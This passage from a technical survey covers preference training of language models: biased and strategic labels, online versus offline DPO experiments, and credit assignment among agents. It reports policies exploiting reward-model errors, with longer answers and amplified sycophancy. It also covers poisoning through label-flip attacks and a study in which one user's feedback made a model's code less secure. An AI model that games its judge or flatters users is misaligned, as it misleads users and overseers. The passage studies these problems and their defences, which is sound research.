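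The method has to start from an ordinary DPO fit, because reversing every label and every weight leaves its objective unchanged. It works only if that first fit points in roughly the right direction. If most labels on some type of request are wrong, the method may therefore change the few that are right.

### Error that depends on content

Judges may favour long answers, flattering answers or answers that grant a request. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, call this content-aware noise. For a single bias, they model the observed preferences as a mixture:

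$$p_{\text{observed}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{true}}+\varepsilon\,p_{\text{bias}}$$

As the dataset grows, the average label approaches *p*_observed, not *p*_true. Suppose 60% of people actually prefer the shorter of two answers, but 30% of the labels come from judges who always pick the longer one. The shorter answer then gets 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, of the votes and loses. If 30% of the labels had been flipped at random instead, it would have got 54% and still won. Content-dependent error can therefore reverse a majority, which random flips at a rate below 50% never do. When this happens, collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

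Training can amplify a small bias in labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers bias from a rater's state while judging, which raters working under the same conditions may share. In its example, the bias raises how often raters choose one of two outputs from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score difference of 0.12. If the two outputs were equally likely before training, the optimal policy under the usual KL penalty with β = 0.1 would produce the favored output 77% of the time.

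Afzali and colleagues added biased labels to existing datasets and tested several methods on the language model Llama-2-7B. Their own method requires a small extra dataset for each bias, in which a high proportion of the labels are biased. The model first learns from this data to imitate the bias whenever a special marker appears in the prompt. In the main training, a label has less influence if the model would already predict it when imitating the bias.

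With 15% of labels favouring harmful answers, the model trained with the new method had a harmfulness score of 2.94, compared with 3.67 for ordinary DPO and 3.96 for Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for random flips. With 30% of labels favouring long answers, answers averaged 363 tokens with the new method, 407 with ordinary DPO and 450 with the random-flip correction. However, GPT-4 judged the random-flip correction best for overall quality, preferring it to reference answers in 57% of comparisons, compared with 49% for the new method. GPT-4 may have favoured the longer answers. The new method also needs an extra dataset for the bias, which a developer who doesn't suspect the bias won't have.

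These experiments used artificial biases, but real annotators also err in consistent directions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. The result therefore depends on which annotators the developer keeps, and those who remain may still be wrong, since people can be consistently biased.

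Users who judge answers to their own requests may be especially prone to errors that depend on the answer's content. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines the relevant bias as a tendency to endorse whatever stance the user signalled, and conjectures that it is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, as with live feedback. Users may also make errors because they are polite or easily manipulated.

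One defence is to restrict what the reward model can learn. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum of the items in a written rubric. If no item records whether the user approves of a text, the model is less able to learn to give approved texts higher scores. The developer can also require the weights on desirable behaviour to be zero or positive, so that biased labels cannot make that behaviour lower the reward.

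### When labellers misreport on purpose

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study strategic feedback for a single policy, with *k* labellers who each judge a fixed set of examples. Each labeller has a reward function of their own, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across labellers. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can do better by labelling according to a false reward function, whatever the other labellers do:

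$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i\big(\pi(D_i^*,D_{-i})\big)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[J_i\big(\pi(\tilde D_i,D_{-i})\big)\right]$$

Here *J_i* is how much labeller *i* truly values the resulting policy. *D_i** is that labeller's honest data, the version with a tilde is the same labeller's dishonest data, and *D*_{−i} is everyone else's data.

A small example from the paper shows how ordinary methods fail this test. Suppose labeller 1 cares only about accuracy and labeller 2 only about friendliness. Reply A scores 0.5 on both, while reply B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. If both labellers are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so a method that maximises total value chooses A. But labeller 1 can pretend to dislike friendliness as much as they like accuracy. A's total then drops to 0.5, and the method chooses B. Labeller 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeller 2's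 falls from 0.5 to 0. The same lie can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

Labellers who give only binary choices can still exaggerate. A labeller with a mild preference who answers honestly would pick the preferred option in perhaps 60% of similar comparisons. If they pick it every time instead, the fitted reward function will represent the preference as very strong.

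In the worst case, one strategic labeller can do almost unlimited harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an example in which all the other labellers gain a lot from reply A and nothing from reply B, while the strategic labeller gains nothing from A and a tiny amount from B. By claiming to care intensely about a feature of B that nobody values, the strategic labeller gets B chosen, and the others lose what they would have gained from A.

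Strategyproofness can also lower welfare. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with *k* labellers can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable welfare, even with unlimited data. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. For three or more options, a strategyproof voting rule must always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. A rule that uses chance can only mix rules of these kinds. Suppose the rule follows labeller 1, who values reply A at 1 and reply B at 0.99, while 99 others value A at 0 and B at 1. The rule picks A, worth 1 in total, although B is worth 99.99.

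### The pessimistic median

To avoid this drawback, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and replace the average with a median. Suppose five labellers report how much weight the model should give to brevity: 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean and the median are both 0.5. If the last labeller raises their report to 2.3, the mean rises to the 0.8 they wanted, but the median stays at 0.5. They could move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which would lower it.

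Their algorithm, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's reward weights from their own labels.
2. Form a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. Take the median across labellers for each feature separately, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

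The guarantees assume that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently. In that case, labellers cannot gain by misstating their view on one feature to influence another. The example with accuracy and friendliness violates the second assumption, because the policy could only increase accuracy by giving up friendliness. Real replies involve similar trade-offs, for instance between brevity and detail.

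If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, it would be fully strategyproof. Because it has to estimate them from noisy labels, it is only approximately so. With *d* features and *n* labels per person, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{gain from lying}\;\lesssim\;\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},\qquad \text{loss of welfare}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^*k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

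The factor κ_i is small if labeller *i*'s examples cover everything that any policy might do. This requirement is strong because a lie could lead to any policy. The factor κ* depends only on coverage of the best policy. Quadrupling the number of labellers halves the first term of the welfare bound but quadruples the second, unless each person also provides more labels. These bounds are of little use for customers who only ever click once.

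The first term also uses the median as an estimate of the mean, which is reasonable only if opinions are spread fairly evenly around the centre. If four in five labellers want a weight of 0.1 on some feature and the rest want −1, the median is 0.1 and the mean is −0.12, no matter how many labellers there are. The algorithm would then promote a feature that lowers average welfare.

Another way to limit exaggeration is to count only which side each person takes. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that rules that do this are strategyproof if people's rewards are weighted sums of known features. One of these rules answers each question the way a randomly chosen labeller would. Ordinary RLHF has the same average effect if labellers always pick the option they prefer and the training questions match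 those the model will face. This is consistent with the earlier examples because the settings differ. In those examples, the method picks the reply with the highest total score, whereas in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, answers vary in line with the votes and labellers can't express how strongly they feel.

As a result, such a rule can badly hurt a small group with strong preferences when a large majority slightly prefers the opposite. The worst-case welfare loss is unbounded, but Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses on four real datasets on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model replies.

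Some researchers aim for something weaker than strategyproofness. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) offers a method that bounds how much a group can gain by lying, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends voting rules that are harder to manipulate than simple averaging.

None of these rules makes customers' interests match the shop's. A median limits the influence of one customer who exaggerates, but if most customers want refunds they are not owed, the median of their honest feedback still favours granting them.

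### Attackers who choose which labels to corrupt

An attacker who wants only to cause damage may flip the labels that would cause the most. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence for this case. In a log-linear policy, flipping a label changes the training gradient by an amount that does not depend on the model's current parameters. The developer can therefore calculate before training which flips would change the gradient most, without knowing which labels are false. The defence removes the *K* pairs whose flips could have the largest effect, or gives them less weight.

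Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 preference pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, measuring how far the resulting policy was from one trained on clean data. When the attack targeted the most influential pairs, removing them reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attack steered training towards a chosen policy, the distance was 0.118 with both removal and a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, compared with 0.130 with the penalty alone. The developer must choose *K* at least as large as the true number of flips. Removing unflipped pairs discards information, and at lower rates of corruption this loss can outweigh the benefit. The main experiments trained a simple policy on fixed text features, not a full language model.

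The main results for several agents come from Nika and colleagues. In their contamination model, an attacker inspects the whole dataset and arbitrarily changes up to a fraction ε of the entries, where the changes may affect both the recorded runs and the preference bits. The defence starts with trimmed estimation, which fits each agent's reward while leaving out the entries that fit worst. It then minimises the estimated Nash gap, as in the method behind the second coverage theorem, but uses value estimates that are robust to outliers.

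The remaining error depends on coverage. With uniform coverage, the part of the Nash gap due to corruption is roughly proportional to ε, the share of corrupted data. With unilateral coverage (only an equilibrium and lone deviations from it), the bound is proportional to √ε. Ignoring all other factors, 1% corruption contributes 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Reducing corruption from 4% to 1% divides the contribution by four with uniform coverage, but only by two with unilateral coverage. Adding more data with the same share of corruption does not remove this error in either case.

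Both bounds assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, that honest labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that a limit on ε is known. The bound for uniform coverage contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run and is at least 148 for five steps. The bound for unilateral coverage grows more slowly with length, so it can be smaller for long runs. It is still unknown whether the square root can be avoided under unilateral coverage.

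Nika and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for the weaker goal of a coarse correlated equilibrium, with the same √ε dependence. All these results concern abstract games. In the support desk, where the three agents share one click, a single false click would distort the training of all three.

### Auditing a fixed dataset and learning from live users

Developers can check a fixed dataset before training on it. They can also have several people label the same pair, which avoids the limit that Luo and colleagues proved for single labels. If five people each err independently 20% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. Taking the majority doesn't correct a bias that all five share.

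Automatic checks are less reliable. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a method that estimates during training how likely each label is to be flipped. When 20% of labels were flipped on purpose, the method gave a randomly chosen flipped label a higher estimate than a randomly chosen intact one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Deleting every pair with a high estimate would therefore remove many correctly labeled pairs and leave many flipped ones.

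In a live loop, usually only one person sees each reply, so there is no second rating to compare with theirs. Users also influence which examples enter the dataset by choosing what to ask. Kleine Buening and colleagues rule this out by assuming fixed examples, so a labeller can change the labels but not which examples are included. Live feedback can also compound errors, because each update changes the replies that users see and rate next.

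*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found, in experiments with simulated feedback on single models, that one ordinary user's prompts and ratings could lastingly change a model's factual claims and make its code less secure. Developers have often considered feedback from ordinary users low-risk because many other ratings dilute each person's influence and users cannot write the model's replies.

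Developers can regain some of the advantages of a fixed dataset by storing live feedback and checking it before each update. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a test for unvetted users. The developer shows them replies from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to labels from users who tend to prefer the better model's replies. This can identify careless users, but a strategic user could answer honestly on most topics and lie only about one, such as refunds.

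## Experiments comparing offline labels with fresh samples

A developer with a fixed, checked set of human preference labels can train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, or fit a reward model to them and use it to score fresh samples, meaning new answers the policy generates during training. Both methods start from the same human judgements, so comparing them shows what fresh samples add. Training with fresh samples has usually given better results, often by a wide margin. However, each experiment trained only a single model, and a program rather than a person judged the fresh samples.

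### A matched comparison

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison on four public datasets of human preferences. The datasets covered summaries, helpful replies, harmless replies, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models.

The researchers trained a large "golden" preference model on the human labels and used it to relabel all the pairs. This model replaced the human judges in both the training data and the final evaluation. The researchers trained the offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to judge new answers as the policy generated them.

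Both policies had 770 million parameters, started from the same model and minimised the same loss. This was IPO (identity preference optimisation), a relative of DPO:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \big(h(y_c) - h(y_r) - m\big)^2$$

As in DPO, *h* measures how much more likely an output has become since training began. Training pushes the difference in *h* between the chosen and rejected outputs towards a fixed target *m*.

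If anything, the design favoured the offline policy. Its labels came directly from the golden model, while the online policy learned from an imperfect copy of it. The researchers also tried several training settings for the offline policy but only one for the online policy.

They used the golden model to measure how often each policy's answers beat those of a fixed reference policy, and KL divergence to measure how far each policy had moved from the starting model. Both win rates rose and then fell as the policies began to exploit errors in their training signal. At the same KL divergence, the online policy generally won more often, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was wide for summaries and helpful replies and narrower for the other two datasets. The comparison does not hold compute equal, and online training uses more because it requires an extra model and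 constant sampling.

### Testing the explanations

Tang and colleagues tested whether the online policy did better because it saw a greater variety of answers. They saved every pair from the online run with its label and trained a new policy on the saved data. Using the pairs in their original order repeats the online run. When the pairs were in random order, the new policy saw the same answers with the same labels but did little better than the ordinary offline policy, except on the Chatbot Arena data. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The timing of an answer therefore matters, and an answer seems to help most while the policy is still likely to write something like it.

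Another possibility was that the answers in the fixed datasets were too poor. Tang and colleagues replaced them with answers from the finished online policy, again labelled by the golden model. The offline policy trained on these was only slightly better than the starting model. In theory, offline training should improve on whichever policy wrote the data, but here it did much worse than that policy. They suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the data could include any possible answer. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model, even though those answers were worse.

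Classification accuracy might also explain the difference. A policy can serve as a classifier by choosing the answer with the higher *h*. Separate preference models classified pairs more accurately than policies of the same size, so the online policy may have learned from more accurate labels. But among the offline policies, those that classified better did not tend to write better answers. The offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed slightly below 50% and still wrote better answers. An online policy's training pairs change with every update, so it never trains on one set long enough to classify it well. Each update instead makes the better of its current answers more likely.

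With a loss function that only imitates the better answer in each pair, online training still did better on most datasets, but the gap disappeared for Chatbot Arena. The shuffled online data worked about as well as online training with this loss, so coverage may be the main factor for imitation.

Finally, the researchers trained policies with up to 11 billion parameters. The gap narrowed slowly as the policies grew, and it is unclear whether it would close for much larger models.

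### Why fixed pairs become less useful

Fixed pairs contain an older model's outputs, so they reveal few of the current model's mistakes. Suppose the support desk's writer used to be curt, and most of the labelled pairs contrast curt replies with friendly ones. Training makes the writer friendlier, but it also starts promising refunds that the shop does not owe. If no pair contains such a promise, nothing in the data discourages it. With fresh samples, the promises appear in the next batch, where a good judge can mark them down.

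The DPO loss can even encourage this kind of drift, because it can fall while both replies in a pair become less likely. If the chosen and rejected replies each start with a probability of 0.10 and fall to 0.05 and 0.01 respectively, a total probability of 0.14 has moved to replies outside the pair. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, every training method made the chosen answers in the fixed dataset less likely, and offline training reduced their likelihood the most.

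Policies can change a lot during training. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an early project at Anthropic in which the trained model's probability for an answer was on average more than e²⁵, or about 70 billion, times the starting model's. In an answer of 250 tokens (words or parts of words), the probability of each token has to rise by only about 10% to produce a ratio that large.

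Fresh samples add no information about what people want, because the reward model that scores them learned only from the labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, training directly on the labels and training on fresh samples produce the same policy, regardless of how many labels there are or what they cover. The proof assumes that training always finds the exact optimum and that the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions.

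To find out why practice differs, Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise text, using DPO for both online and offline training. Their best-supported explanation was that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A simple judge is easier to learn from limited data, and online training then only has to search among policies that a simple judge rates highly. For the support desk, "never promise a refund that the account does not justify" is a single rule for a judge, but the writer has to apply it in many different replies. This explanation fits Tang and colleagues' finding that preference models classify better than policies of the same size. It also suggests that fresh samples should help less on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

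### Relabelling in rounds

The developers of early versions of Claude and Llama 2 collected new preference labels on their models' latest outputs in successive rounds. Dong and colleagues wanted groups that could not afford human labels for each round to be able to use this approach, so they used a reward model trained on a broad mix of public preference data instead. They started with a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on worked examples and ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. In each round, the reward model ranked several new answers to every prompt, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. The researchers then trained the policy with DPO on all the pairs collected so far.

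On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the resulting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 31.3%, compared with 22.5% for ordinary offline DPO and 10.2% for the starting model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, the three models scored 29.1, 22.4 and 5.6, respectively. The two DPO models scored about the same on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

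The choice of reward model mattered as much as the fresh samples. When Dong and colleagues repeated the procedure with another reward model that more strongly preferred long answers, the AlpacaEval win rate was 20.7%, below that of offline DPO. Adding a length penalty to their own reward model raised the win rate to 38.1% but lowered the Arena-Hard score to 22.1. Fresh samples therefore may not improve results if the reward model has a bias that the policy can exploit.

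Online AI feedback, a related method from 2024, replaces the reward model with a language model that chooses between two fresh answers throughout training. Dong and colleagues cite it among many experiments in which online versions of DPO and similar methods beat the offline versions.

### How fresh the samples need to be

Constant sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers want to know how often they need to update the model that writes the answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested this at Meta with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their "semi-online" training, a copy of the policy writes the answers and receives the policy's latest weights only after a set number of training steps. Training is fully online if the copy is updated after every step and offline if it is never updated.

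A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored the answers to ordinary requests taken from users' conversations with ChatGPT. Language models judged the results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Training | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval, % wins | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
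| DPO, new copy every 100 steps | 58.9 | not tested | not tested |
| DPO, new copy every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new copy every 5 steps | not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved only part of online training's improvement in each test. In mathematics, copying the weights every 100 steps worked as well as copying them at every step, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling does no harm. On ordinary requests, copying them every 100 steps made training unstable, and copying them every 10 steps gave a clearly lower Arena-Hard score than online training. The acceptable delay between copies therefore seems to depend on the task.

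Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that semi-online training would suit agents, because the policy could keep learning while long runs finish. Semi-online training also resembles updating a product's deployed model at intervals, but a deployed model may lag by much more than 100 steps.

Online training also fits the model more closely to its judge, even where the judge is wrong or gives no useful signal. With the reward model as judge, answers grew longer during training, and the researchers had to correct for length when choosing which version to keep. Online DPO on ordinary requests alone reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on ordinary requests and mathematics problems together avoided this drop, reaching 57.3% in mathematics and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

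### Fresh labels as well as fresh samples

In these experiments, the reward model stays the same while the policy changes, but Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated both in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained Gemma, a model with 9 billion parameters, on choices from a simulated judge, which was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

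The offline method collected choices only between answers from the starting model. The online method worked in batches of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, and the simulator chose between two of them. The researchers used these choices to update the reward model, which then ranked all 16 answers and supplied further pairs for training the policy. In the most efficient version, the reward model also estimated its own uncertainty, and this estimate guided which two answers the simulator compared.

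This version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. The researchers expect a thousandfold advantage at a million choices, but this is an extrapolation, since they had only 200,000 training prompts. The tenfold result also doesn't isolate the effect of fresh sampling, because the method chose its questions carefully and included a change to the update rule that prevented a collapse late in training. Online training without a reward model beat offline training by much less. One reason may be that a reward model can learn from a few labelled answers and then score many unlabelled ones.

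The same simulator supplied the training labels and judged the final results, so the experiment measures how efficiently the policy learned the simulator's preferences. People would give feedback more slowly and less consistently than the simulator did.

All these comparisons used automatic judges, which limits what they can show about live feedback. A reward model or language model can score any number of answers immediately, while a customer usually reacts to one and may not react at all. These experiments may therefore exaggerate how much a live system would gain. They could also miss a benefit, because new human labels can correct a reward model's mistakes. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the labelled answers, and they never gave it new labels.

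### Arguments for offline training

Offline training is simpler and cheaper than online training, and better methods might reduce its disadvantage. *Explicit Preference Optimization* points out that most comparisons of the two used DPO or similar losses, so the results may reflect the weaknesses of those losses. Better losses could also help online training, since many online methods apply DPO to fresh pairs.

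The paper's main criticism is that DPO changes a model even where it already matches people's preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, and the starting model writes A 1.5 times as often as B. The proportions already agree. But with β = 0.1 and many labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the model writes A about 86 times as often as B. The proposed alternative, EXPO, compares the model's proportions directly with people's preferences. One version minimises

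$$\Big(p_\theta - \big[\lambda\,p_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\lambda)\,p^*\big]\Big)^2$$

Here *p*_θ is the trained model's probability of A divided by its combined probability of A and B, *p*_ref is the same fraction for the starting model, and *p** is the share of people who prefer A. In the example, *p*_ref and *p** are both 0.6, so the best policy leaves the proportions unchanged.

With Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, EXPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.3%, compared with 16.7% for DPO. Without the adjustment, both had a win rate of 14.6%. The experiments compared EXPO only with other offline methods, so they do not show whether it could match online training. Fresh samples would also lead towards the ratio of 86 to 1 in the example with replies A and B, because ordinary RLHF has the same optimum as DPO. That ratio is a fault if the developer wants a mix that reflects people's different preferences,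 but not if the developer wants the most popular reply.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that even for DPO, pairs from other sources can work better than fresh ones, depending on how far the model's alignment has progressed. With the same amount of sampling, fresh pairs gave better results once the model had reached what the paper calls the preference fine-tuning stage. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise, which is to generate one batch of answers from the current model before training and mix the resulting pairs into an existing dataset. This avoids keeping a judge available throughout training.

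### Agents that use tools or work over several turns

For agents, a fresh sample may be a whole conversation or a long series of tool calls, so online training requires far more resources. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that comparing pairs of long conversations is often impractical, and proposes updating the policy between rounds of deployment instead. Other methods reuse old runs but sample some new actions.

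*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined stored conversations with fresh samples to train an agent that asks a collaborator questions and then writes a Python function. A language model played the collaborator. The researchers collected 15,000 conversations in advance and trained a critic, a model that scores each turn. At each point in a stored conversation, the current policy wrote sixteen possible next turns. The critic ranked them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer turns from the better half. The researchers did not continue the conversations from these new turns.

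With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this method solved 40.4% of the test tasks. DPO on fixed pairs of whole conversations solved 34.4%, imitation of successful conversations solved 28.2%, and the untrained model solved 22.4%. On a web-design task, the method's pages beat GPT-4o's in 48.2% of comparisons, against 42.8% for DPO on fixed pairs.

Much of this advantage came from giving the critic the correct solution during training. Without it, the method solved 31.2% of the programming tasks, fewer than DPO on fixed pairs. So fresh candidate turns did not help when the critic had only the information available to the agent. Zhou and colleagues left out fully online methods because collecting new conversations with people would be costly, so their results do not show how much better those methods might perform.

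*OffSeeker* (2026) argues that agents for long research tasks can be trained without online reinforcement learning. Its policy first learned from worked examples and then produced several complete runs for each task. Pairing the two best runs with the two worst gave up to four preference pairs per task, about 21,000 in total, for a single stage of DPO. These pairs stayed fixed during training, but they came from the same model that DPO started with. Tang and colleagues got their best offline results with this kind of data.

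A policy's own samples may not include a good approach. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) takes each chosen action from an expert's recorded run and uses the current policy's fresh attempt at the same step as the rejected action. The paper reports that, in tests of tool use, retail customer service and web browsing, small agents trained this way did better than agents trained with several reinforcement-learning and preference methods. The method assumes that the expert's action is always better, so it tests learning from demonstrations more than from judgements.

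None of these comparisons involved training a multi-agent system, and the earlier experiment with a software team changed only the agents' prompts. In a team, fresh samples would reflect the messages that each agent currently receives from the others, but judging a new router message by its result requires running the researcher and the writer too. A developer could avoid these extra runs by training a critic to judge each agent's messages directly. Zhou and colleagues used a critic in this way for the turns of a single agent.

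## Experiments on dividing one verdict among several agents

In the refund example, the customer gave one thumbs-down to the work of a router, a researcher and a writer. To train all three, the developer has to turn that click into three signals. Experiments with teams of language models show that dividing the reward often helps, but the gain is usually a few points, and sometimes a shared reward does just as well. In all of these experiments an automatic check supplied the reward, so they don't test how well the methods work with verdicts from people.

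### Four ways to divide the thumbs-down

The simplest method gives every agent the same reward. Suppose each of the three agents does its part well 80% of the time, and customers approve only when all three do. The researcher's good notes still get a thumbs-down 36% of the time, because the router or the writer may fail, while its bad notes always get one. Good notes get a higher reward on average, so the researcher can learn from the shared reward if there are enough runs. With ten such agents, a good note would get a thumbs-down 87% of the time, and learning would need far more runs.

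A judge model can instead read the record and rate each agent or message. It might find that the writer left out when the pending charge would lapse, even though the researcher had reported it. This takes no extra runs, but the ratings come from the judge model, not the customer.

In a counterfactual re-run, the developer removes one agent or replaces one message, runs the rest of the job again, and compares the new score with the original.

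Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, extend this to every combination of agents. Suppose the router stays fixed and the developer knows how well the desk does with and without the other two agents:

| Agents at work | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Researcher alone | 0.2 |
| Writer alone | 0.4 |
| Both | 1.0 |

If the researcher joins first, it adds 0.2. If it joins after the writer, it raises the score from 0.4 to 1.0 and adds 0.6. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The writer adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, so its value is 0.6. The two values add up to the full score of 1.0. With *n* agents there are *n*! possible joining orders, and the general formula averages over all of them:

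$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{o}\Big(v(B_o+i)-v(B_o)\Big)$$

Here *B_o* is the group of agents that join before agent *i* in order *o*, *B_o* + *i* is that group plus agent *i*, and *v* is the score when only the given group works. Three agents have 8 combinations and ten have 1,024, so exact values soon require a lot of computation.

Removing one agent at a time takes less computation than calculating Shapley values but assigns different credit. The score falls by 0.6 without the researcher and by 0.8 without the writer. These credits add up to 1.4 because both agents get full credit for the 0.4 they earn only by working together. Shapley values split that 0.4 equally between them.

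### Training the agents together

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained several models at once so that each could adapt to the others. The models first answer a question separately. Over the next turns they read one another's answers and revise their own, and the majority answer counts as final. A verifier, a model trained on questions with known answers, estimates the chance that each answer is correct, and people give no rewards.

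The reward for an answer combines the verifier's score for that answer with the scores of all the agents' later answers. Suppose an answer in the second of three turns scores 0.2, and the answers in the third turn average 0.9. If both turns have equal weight, the earlier answer earns 0.55. A model can therefore be rewarded for a wrong answer that helps the others find the right one.

In the main experiment, Park and colleagues trained two copies of Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and tested three copies together. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another. Discussion did not improve the untrained models' accuracy, but it did improve that of the trained ones. The skill also carried over between tasks:

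| Trained on | Tested on | Models | First turn, % correct | Third turn, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7 | 64.0 |
| ANLI | GSM8K | Trained | 67.7 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K | ANLI | Untrained | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| GSM8K | ANLI | Trained | 48.2 | 50.7 |

When the trained models answered without seeing any discussion, they did about as well as the original model. Training therefore seems to have improved their use of one another's answers rather than their knowledge. A model trained instead to imitate the best tenth of 12,800 recorded debates scored 11 points below the untrained model in the third turn.

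A simple game shows why joint training might matter. In each of two turns, an agent can give a safe answer worth 0.6 or contribute an exploratory idea worth 0.4. If both agents explore in the first turn, each earns 1 in the second. Against a fixed partner that explores with probability *p*, exploring pays only if

$$(1-0.6)\,p\;\ge\;0.6-0.4$$

which means that *p* must be at least 0.5. An agent trained alongside a less helpful partner learns to work alone, even though both would gain by changing together. In longer simulated games, Park and colleagues found that agents trained against a fixed partner tended to avoid collaboration even when the partner collaborated 50% to 70% of the time. Agents trained together collaborated much more.

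Applying this reward to the support desk would require a score for every message, while the customer scores only the last one.

### Re-running without one agent

Counterfactual credit policy optimisation (CCPO) needs only a score for the final answer. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests it with two agents on mathematics problems. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Solver also answers the same problem without the Thinker's help, and the Thinker's credit is the difference between the two scores.

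If the Solver is right both with and without the Thinker, the Thinker gets no credit, whereas a shared reward would have encouraged whatever the Thinker wrote. If the Solver is right only without the Thinker, the Thinker's credit is negative. The Solver can't be tested the same way, because without it there would be no answer. Its reward combines the scores from both runs.

A program checked the answers against known solutions. With GRPO as the training algorithm, CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than a shared reward on MATH500, the test closest to the training problems, for all four models. Results on other tests varied. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B:

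| Test | Before training | Shared reward | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| Gaokao2023 | 57.4 | 57.7 | 59.7 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| AIME25 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| AMC23 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 45.0 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, and AIME25 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. With OLMo3-7B and another training algorithm, the shared reward scored higher even on MATH500, at 87.0% against 84.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared reward stays competitive when the Solver can solve many problems alone. CCPO also used more computation because of its additional runs.

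SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), applies the same idea to larger teams. A planner splits a research question into subtasks, and workers use search tools to complete them. One model plays all the roles, with a different prompt for each. Each agent's reward has three parts: whether the final answer matches a known one, how much that agent contributed, and whether its tool calls were valid.

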